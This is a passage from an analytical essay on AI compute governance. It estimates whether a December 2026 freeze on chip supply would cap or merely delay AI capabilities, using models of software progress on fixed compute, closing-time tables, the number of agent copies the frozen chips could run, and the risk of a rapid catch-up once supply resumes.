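Speeding up overall progress takes a much larger increase in labour. In Cotra's calculation, effective compute grows through both larger training runs and better software. If each contributes half of the growth and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and experimental compute are equally important in research, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

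Data on coding support the same conclusion less directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. But with Tadepalli's exponents, doubling labour on fixed chips would speed up software progress by only 46%.

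Cotra's tenfold figure can't show whether labour can replace compute, because the calculation assumes that σ is 1. The employees' estimate is more independent. If they are right and labour has risen about tenfold, research effort on fixed experimental compute would double with a σ of 0.5 and rise 3.5-fold with a σ of 1. Both are compatible with software progress two to three times as fast as before. But if σ is 0.5, AI labour has already provided nearly all the acceleration it can without more chips, whereas if σ is 1, it could keep adding more. The evidence from Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether a freeze would soon stop the acceleration.

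Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also draws a limited conclusion from Anthropic's progress. It counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks, which an earlier version described as the view that progress can't speed up when growth in labour accelerates but growth in compute doesn't. It doesn't test the more moderate views that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute eventually limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

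METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers. Anthropic also expected to keep buying chips, so the finding is only weak evidence about what would happen if the company could buy no more.

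### A later jump from reinforcement learning

Other explanations would give AI labour a smaller role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger began in 2024, compares Anthropic's acceleration with an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

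This would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The earlier period in its comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of OpenAI's faster progress. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The timing doesn't match perfectly, though, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The delayed benefit would therefore have to come from using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Outsiders also can't check whether the redacted evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation. Both explanations could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI labour later sustained it.

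The distinction matters because a freeze would affect the two causes differently. A developer moves to large-scale reinforcement learning only once, and much of the later gain may depend on using more chips for it. AI labour could keep improving on fixed chips, at least until a shortage of experiments limited its usefulness.

Whatever caused the acceleration, a freeze in December 2026 would begin while software was improving unusually fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, software that improves two to three times as fast as before would keep effective compute growing at 1 to 1.5 times its old overall rate, even if training runs stopped growing. So progress in the first months of a freeze might look much like it did before the acceleration.

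The first model's table uses the older rate of software progress. If software everywhere were improving twice as fast as that, the multiplier would reach 26 to 1,250 after ten years instead of twenty, because doubling g in the model's formula has the same effect as doubling the number of years. This projection is probably too optimistic for a developer whose fast start came mainly from extra chips or a one-off change in methods.

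Better data could narrow these possibilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If several companies did so for a few years, researchers could compare periods when labour and experimental compute grew at different rates, and estimate σ without guessing how much compute went to research.

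### Methods that need larger training runs

All the projections so far assume that researchers can find and use new methods on runs of a fixed size. But a method that saves a larger share of compute in larger runs could become more valuable after its discovery simply because the next models were bigger. If the stock of chips were frozen, this gain would eventually stop.

Davidson argues that this biases estimates of r, which researchers often calculate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If larger training runs inflated the measured gains in efficiency, r on fixed chips will be lower than the historical estimate. Davidson expects the correction to be small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time.

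In his invented example of yearly measurements, the efficiency gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold if runs stay the same size, which reduces the multiplier's growth rate by about a quarter. Applying this correction to the first model lowers the ten-year gain from 13.5-fold to about 10-fold for b = 1, and from 180-fold to about 90-fold for b = 0.3. It would also lower the estimated range of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.9–1.4. At the low end of the new range, an explosion would be impossible even with σ above 1.

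Longer-term evidence suggests a larger correction. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of under 100-fold at small scale between 2012 and 2023, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year. If software were improving at that rate when the freeze began, ten years would give about a 5-fold gain for b = 1 and a 15-fold gain for b = 0.3. These figures are probably too low for current methods, since the experiments left out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, but they show how much of the usual rate of progress might depend on training runs getting larger.

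This limit might not affect a leading developer for several years. Its chips could support much larger runs than any so far, so it could keep benefiting from methods that work best at scale. But once the stock of chips stopped growing, every larger run would leave fewer chips for experiments. A 100-day run on all of OpenAI's chips would use 27% of its computing for the year, compared with about 5% for all its final runs in a normal year. If research still got half of the company's computing, the share left for experiments would fall from about 45% to 23%. Software progress that year would be about half as fast if λ is 1, and about a fifth slower if λ is 0.3.

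## Deciding whether a freeze caps capability or delays it

A freeze caps a capability only if better software never closes the gap between the computation the capability needs and what the frozen chips can supply. It takes five steps to decide whether this is true of a given capability.

1. **Capability.** Choose something specific enough to have a training cost, such as an AI agent that completes half of the software tasks that take people a working year.
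2. **Requirement.** Express that training cost in the software of December 2026.
3. **Shortfall.** Divide the requirement by the training ceiling of whoever might attempt the run.
4. **Closing time.** Work out how long software would take to improve by that factor on fixed chips.
5. **Delay.** Subtract the time the same improvement would have taken if chip supply had continued.

The working-year agent needs about 7.8 × 10^30 FLOP with early-2026 software, according to the estimate based on the Llama and Qwen models. Ten months of software improvement at 3.5-fold a year lowers this to about 2.8 × 10^30 FLOP. One developer can supply 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 1/115 of that amount.

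For the closing time, we can rearrange the earlier formula for software progress on fixed chips:

**t = (S^b − 1) / (b × g)**

S is the shortfall, g is the growth rate of software on the day of the freeze (1.25, or 3.5-fold a year), and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If software keeps improving at the same rate (b = 0), the shortfall closes in t = ln S / g years, which is 3.8 years for the 115-fold shortfall. Closing it takes 8.4 years if b is 0.3 and 91 years if b is 1.

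Without the freeze, if chips had kept growing 2.5-fold a year and software 3.5-fold, effective compute would have grown 8.75-fold a year and closed the same gap in 2.2 years. The freeze therefore delays the working-year agent by 1.6 to 89 years. If a government pooled all the world's chips, the shortfall would be only 16-fold and would close in 12 years even with b at 1.

### Closing times for different shortfalls

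The next table gives the closing time in years for four shortfalls. The columns marked "AI labour" assume that AI can already do all of researchers' work and partly replace experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 1).

| Shortfall | Growing chips | Frozen, steady software | Frozen, b = 0.3, AI labour | Frozen, b = 0.3 | Frozen, b = 1, AI labour | Frozen, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
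| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 270-fold | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 12 | 20 | 215 |
| 10,000-fold | 4.2 | 7.4 | 15 | 40 | 110 | 8,000 |

A freeze does not stop developers from training models that cross the danger thresholds existing models have already crossed, since those thresholds are among the capabilities with no shortfall. The Direct Approach's central requirement is near the 10-fold row, at 6.5 times the world ceiling if software has improved threefold a year since 2023. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 240 times the ceiling. The long-horizon anchor is about 12,000 times the ceiling even if software has improved sixfold a year.

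For a 270-fold shortfall, subtracting the 2.6 years in the "growing chips" column gives a delay of about two years with steady software progress, nine years if b is 0.3, and more than two centuries if b is 1. AI labour shortens the longest delay to about 18 years. That figure overestimates what AI could contribute in December 2026, when Anthropic's models were still less capable than its own engineers, so the right estimate for the first years of a freeze probably lies between the columns with and without AI labour.

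A developer can also reduce the shortfall without better software. Training in 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, and for a year instead of 100 days, raises the ceiling about sevenfold. This nearly eliminates a 10-fold shortfall and cuts a 270-fold one to 37-fold. Better software would then close the 37-fold shortfall in 29 years, instead of 215 years for the original 270-fold one, if b is 1. The developer would have to stop running experiments and serving customers for the year of training.

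The past rate of software progress sets both the size of the shortfall and the speed at which software starts to close it. For the medium-horizon anchor, a rate of threefold a year leaves a 240-fold shortfall, which takes 218 years to close if b is 1. A rate of sixfold a year leaves a shortfall of less than fourfold, which takes about a year and a half to close, also with b at 1. Published estimates include both rates, so for this anchor measurements of past progress matter as much as the theory of how research slows down.

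### When a delay amounts to a cap

In this model, any shortfall closes eventually if the chips last. If they fail at a steady rate, effective compute rises to a peak and then declines, so a shortfall larger than the rise to that peak never closes. The table shows the peak relative to effective compute on the day of the freeze, without help from AI labour.

| Chips lost per year | Peak if b = 0.3 | Peak if b = 1 |
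|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000-fold | 16-fold |
| 5% | 540-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 10% | 65-fold | 3.5-fold |

If b is 1 and 5% of chips fail each year, even a 10-fold shortfall becomes permanent. If b is 0.3, the same failure rate only increases the time needed to close a 270-fold shortfall from 12 years to 19, but a 10% annual failure rate makes that shortfall permanent.

Most freezes would end long before these peaks. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that significantly upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, mainly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, counting permits and other preparation. So if a war destroyed the factories, supply might be returning after about five years. Over that time software would improve 7-fold if b is 1 and 34-fold if b is 0.3, and any capability with a larger shortfall would stay out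 of reach until new chips arrived. For someone planning around such a war, the difference between a closing time of 12 years and one of 215 years doesn't matter, because new chips would probably arrive before either shortfall closed.

A treaty might last longer, in which case it matters what the delay is for. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes governments postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls this a delay. Ten years could be enough for safety research, new laws and institutions, but only if people used the time for them, whereas a full cap would have to hold even if they didn't.

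It is reasonable to call a delay a practical cap when the closing time is well beyond the longest freeze anyone expects to maintain. Closing times above about 30 years should count only as "not for decades", because Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to about six years of data, when computing was growing quickly, and nobody has tested it on decades of fixed computing. A single discovery as important as the transformer could make a figure such as 215 years meaningless.

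### How many copies the frozen chips could run

Even if a freeze fails to prevent developers from training a highly capable model, it might limit the model's effects, because a model transforms the economy only if companies run enough copies of it.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents future hardware could support. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips companies could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result was 30 to 170 million agents using the best models, or nearly 2 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model (reported in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*,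 October issue).

Agents don't sleep, so 30 to 170 million of them would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye compare this with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

These numbers cover chips shipped from 2025 through 2027, and a freeze in December 2026 would prevent the largest year of production. On the sales projections used for the training ceilings, about 36% of the computing power from those three years would exist when the freeze began. Those chips could run a smaller share of the agents, because newer chips seem to be especially good at running them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity would grow 4.6-fold again in 2027 without a freeze, the frozen stock would have 22% of the capacity otherwise expected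 at the end of that year.

The frozen stock could therefore run roughly 7 to 60 million agents on the best models, or 400 to 700 million on the cheap one. The agents on the best models would work as many hours as 30 to 250 million full-time employees. These figures assume that every chip runs agents, leaving none for training or experiments.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates the limit differently. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. An H100 is roughly as fast as a human brain by Carlsmith's method, so 50 million H100-equivalents would match 50 million people. That is within the range above, although the two calculations share little except the chip count.

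Erdil suggests that AI work might become more economically important than human work around the point when AI systems perform more computation than all human brains combined, about 10^25 FLOP per second. The frozen stock of chips can perform about 1/200 of that.

Comparing revenue with wages gives a similar result. Erdil estimates that wages for work that could be done remotely total about $20 trillion a year worldwide. To do work of that value, the frozen stock would have to produce $400,000 a year per H100-equivalent. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and Erdil found that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. It may still be about the same. Stewart's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $105 billion of annual revenue in October 2026, or roughly $9,000 for each H100-equivalent the two companies will probably have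 in December.

The quality of the agents' work is another limit for now. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Counting each agent as a worker therefore overstates what the present stock could do.

### Limiting impact without limiting capability

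The limit on copies would loosen as software improved. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper hardware probably accounts for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves a factor of ten. If that all came from running models more efficiently, fixed chips would close the 200-fold gap to Erdil's benchmark in a little over two years. But part of the fall in price came from lower profit margins, which don't let a chip run more copies, so closing the gap would probably take longer.

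Even a ban on training would not stop these gains. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a pause in which companies must use all their chips to serve customers. It warns that human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

Whether the remaining limit prevents a transformation depends on the kind. Automating most jobs takes the equivalent of hundreds of millions of workers or more, and the frozen stock of chips could not run that many for some years. Accelerating science takes far fewer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that a leading company at the end of 2027 could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That forecast assumes large gains in software and many chips specialised for running models, which a freeze in December 2026 might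 prevent. But even at a tenth of that speed, the copies would do as much thinking as five million researchers working around the clock.

A developer able to train such a model would also be able to run many copies of it. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same utilisation, the same chips could generate 300 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 35 million a second. That is enough for 3.5 million copies producing ten tokens a second each. In practice, utilisation is usually lower when chips generate text, and long tasks need extra memory, but the number would probably still be in the hundreds of thousands or more. In an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise expected that the resources used to train a model could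 run millions of copies of it.

Scarcity would also push the available copies towards the most valuable work. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, even without a freeze. With a fixed supply, prices would rise until many ordinary uses became too expensive. AI companies would have strong reasons to reserve chips for their own research, so a freeze could hold back office automation while leaving AI research well supplied.

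A freeze can therefore limit AI's impact without limiting its capability, but mainly for the part of Karnofsky's definition about jobs and wages. A freeze protects much less against AI that speeds up research.

### Why some expect progress to slow

The case for a cap starts from how much recent progress has depended on growing computation, as Nesov sets out in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post. Between 2022 and 2028, the systems that train the largest models were on course to become about 2,000 times faster because companies spent more each year. Spending cannot rise that fast for long, and once it stops rising, only cheaper chips would add computation, at about 1.4-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050. A freeze would stop even this slower growth.

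Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. Mixture-of-experts models need less computation for the same performance but more training data. In one common design, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion good tokens and could repeat them 14 times, though Nesov doubts this would work well. A run of that size is almost exactly the 8-bit ceiling for one developer in December 2026, so a developer that devoted all its chips to pretraining might get less from the run than the FLOP count suggests.

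Later results have also weakened Nesov's argument that reinforcement learning might draw only limited abilities out of a pretrained model. In early 2025 there was little public evidence that reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. In one set of experiments, models trained to reason did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the originals caught up when they had between 8 and 400 attempts at each problem. This suggested that the training only made existing abilities more reliable. Since then, models have solved open problems in physics, and Anthropic has raised its models' capability scores by more than ten points with almost no change in pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning may still be drawing out abilities the models gained in pretraining, but there was far more to draw out than Nesov feared.

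Erdil argues that discovering new methods takes experimental compute, and that many of the important ones work only in large runs. Erdil therefore sees no reason to expect software to keep improving at anything like its usual rate if compute stopped growing. Erdil also thinks that automating a researcher's job is about as hard as automating remote work in general, because real workplaces involve much more than writing code. If so, AI could not take over research early and use it to overcome the other obstacles.

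In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years. Erdil assumed that data centres would grow to around 10^26 FLOP per second, some 2,000 times the speed of the frozen stock. By this reasoning, a permanent freeze would nearly cap economic transformation, whatever the best single model could do.

However, Erdil calls the arguments against rapid software progress "not very strong". Erdil gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, which is far short of tenfold, and Anthropic's computing power was growing at the time. Erdil also expected the growth of AI revenue to slow, which looks too cautious because Li and Bye put recent growth at the leading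 developers at about fivefold a year.

### Why others expect software to carry on

Others expect AI to take over much of the research before the chip shortage becomes decisive. In Gan's earlier model, progress from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes about 32 months under a freeze, and Kaplan thinks developers could stay at the frontier with runs of 10^26 FLOP. If they are right, the shortfall is small or absent, and experiments matter more than the size of the final run.

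A limit on FLOP alone would get weaker with each improvement in software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this by proposing to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as restrict the size of training runs. The reference freeze has no such prohibition, so it would be weaker in that respect, although it would also stop the supply of chips for every other purpose.

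A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* makes a guess that falls between the two positions. If all growth in computing and hiring stopped, the commenter would expect algorithmic progress to take two or three years to slow to half its speed, because companies that are no longer expanding could make better use of the staff and chips they already have. In the formula above, the growth rate halves after 1/(b × g) years, so the guess corresponds to a b of about 0.27 to 0.40. A 270-fold shortfall would then close in 10 to 17 years. If b were 1, the growth rate would halve in less than ten months.

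The commenter had low confidence in the guess, which dates from 2025, before AI agents did much research. It still seems more plausible than b = 1, because it allows for companies making better use of their existing chips. AI labour would further shorten the time needed to close the shortfall. This makes a permanent cap unlikely for a shortfall of about 10-fold, unless many chips fail, and suggests that a 270-fold shortfall would take between several years and two decades to close. For a 10,000-fold shortfall, even optimists about software could expect success within 20 years only if AI labour replaced a large part of the missing experiments.

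### When supply resumes

A pause in development can make later progress faster if chips pile up during it. Under Plan A, the world keeps building computing capacity while inspectors restrict what developers do with it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal. For a breakdown in 2040, the figure is about 600 times, so a process that would otherwise take a year might take less than a day. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden methods, which a defector could use almost immediately.

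Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a milder version of a freeze, in which one lab pauses while its computing keeps doubling every six months. After a year the lab has four times as many chips. It can then repeat its original research path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, or still use half and move faster than it would have without the pause.

The extra speed after a pause can lower the risk of catastrophe if the pause comes early enough. Gan's scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the lab waits while its model is still fairly harmless and then spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. From about the thirteenth month of the original path onwards, the same pause raises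 the risk, because the lab is waiting with a more dangerous model. Gan's result also assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how fast the lab makes it. If rushing made advances more dangerous, the added risk from the rapid catch-up could outweigh the benefit of pausing early.

A true freeze would provide none of this extra speed. The lab would resume with the same chips or fewer, so if it learned nothing during a year's pause, it would only add a year of exposure to its current model. Time spent on safety research would still help. Gan considers a lab that puts all its chips into safety research for a year and then repeats its original path, while meeting limits on both monthly risk and total delay. In a version where the danger comes only from having the models, this requires safety research to be about 3% more productive than the theoretical minimum if computing grows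 as assumed, and 17% if computing does not grow. Freezing chips would remove some of the strategy's advantage but leave most of it.

The risk of a sudden catch-up after a true freeze depends on how the factories restart. If they restarted at the late-2026 sales rate, they would add about 45 million H100-equivalents in the first year, nearly doubling the frozen stock. Software progress would not immediately return to its old pace, because researchers would already have found many of the easier ideas. After a five-year freeze with b at 1, software would be improving by about 19% a year, and doubling the chips for experiments would raise that to about 41%. Chips and software together would grow more slowly in that year than before the freeze.

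Computing power would grow faster after the freeze if companies kept designing better chips while the factories were closed. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so five years of progress at that rate would make the first new chips ten times as fast. Producing as many chips as in late 2026 would then multiply the world's computing power about tenfold in a year, which is more than chips and software together contributed before the freeze. This is an upper limit because better chips depend partly on new manufacturing processes, which companies would struggle to develop without working factories. Even at that limit, the world's computing power at the end of that year would be only about 4% of what it would have been if chip supply had kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

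Some unused methods would also accumulate, because researchers could discover techniques on small models that help only in runs larger than the frozen chip stock allows. Developers would apply them as soon as they had enough chips. Factories destroyed in a war would reopen one at a time, so these gains would arrive over years. A freeze by treaty would leave factories intact and could end much more abruptly, so the treaty's designers would have reason to plan a gradual restart.

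Historical evidence only weakly supports expecting a sudden jump after a freeze ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a LessWrong post, looks for technologies that quickly made up lost ground after an interruption and finds few. Land speed records partly fit, but the gains did not last. The United States Navy between the world wars may be another example. In most of these cases, though, people stopped working on the technology during the interruption, whereas AI researchers would keep working during the reference freeze, with help from AI systems.
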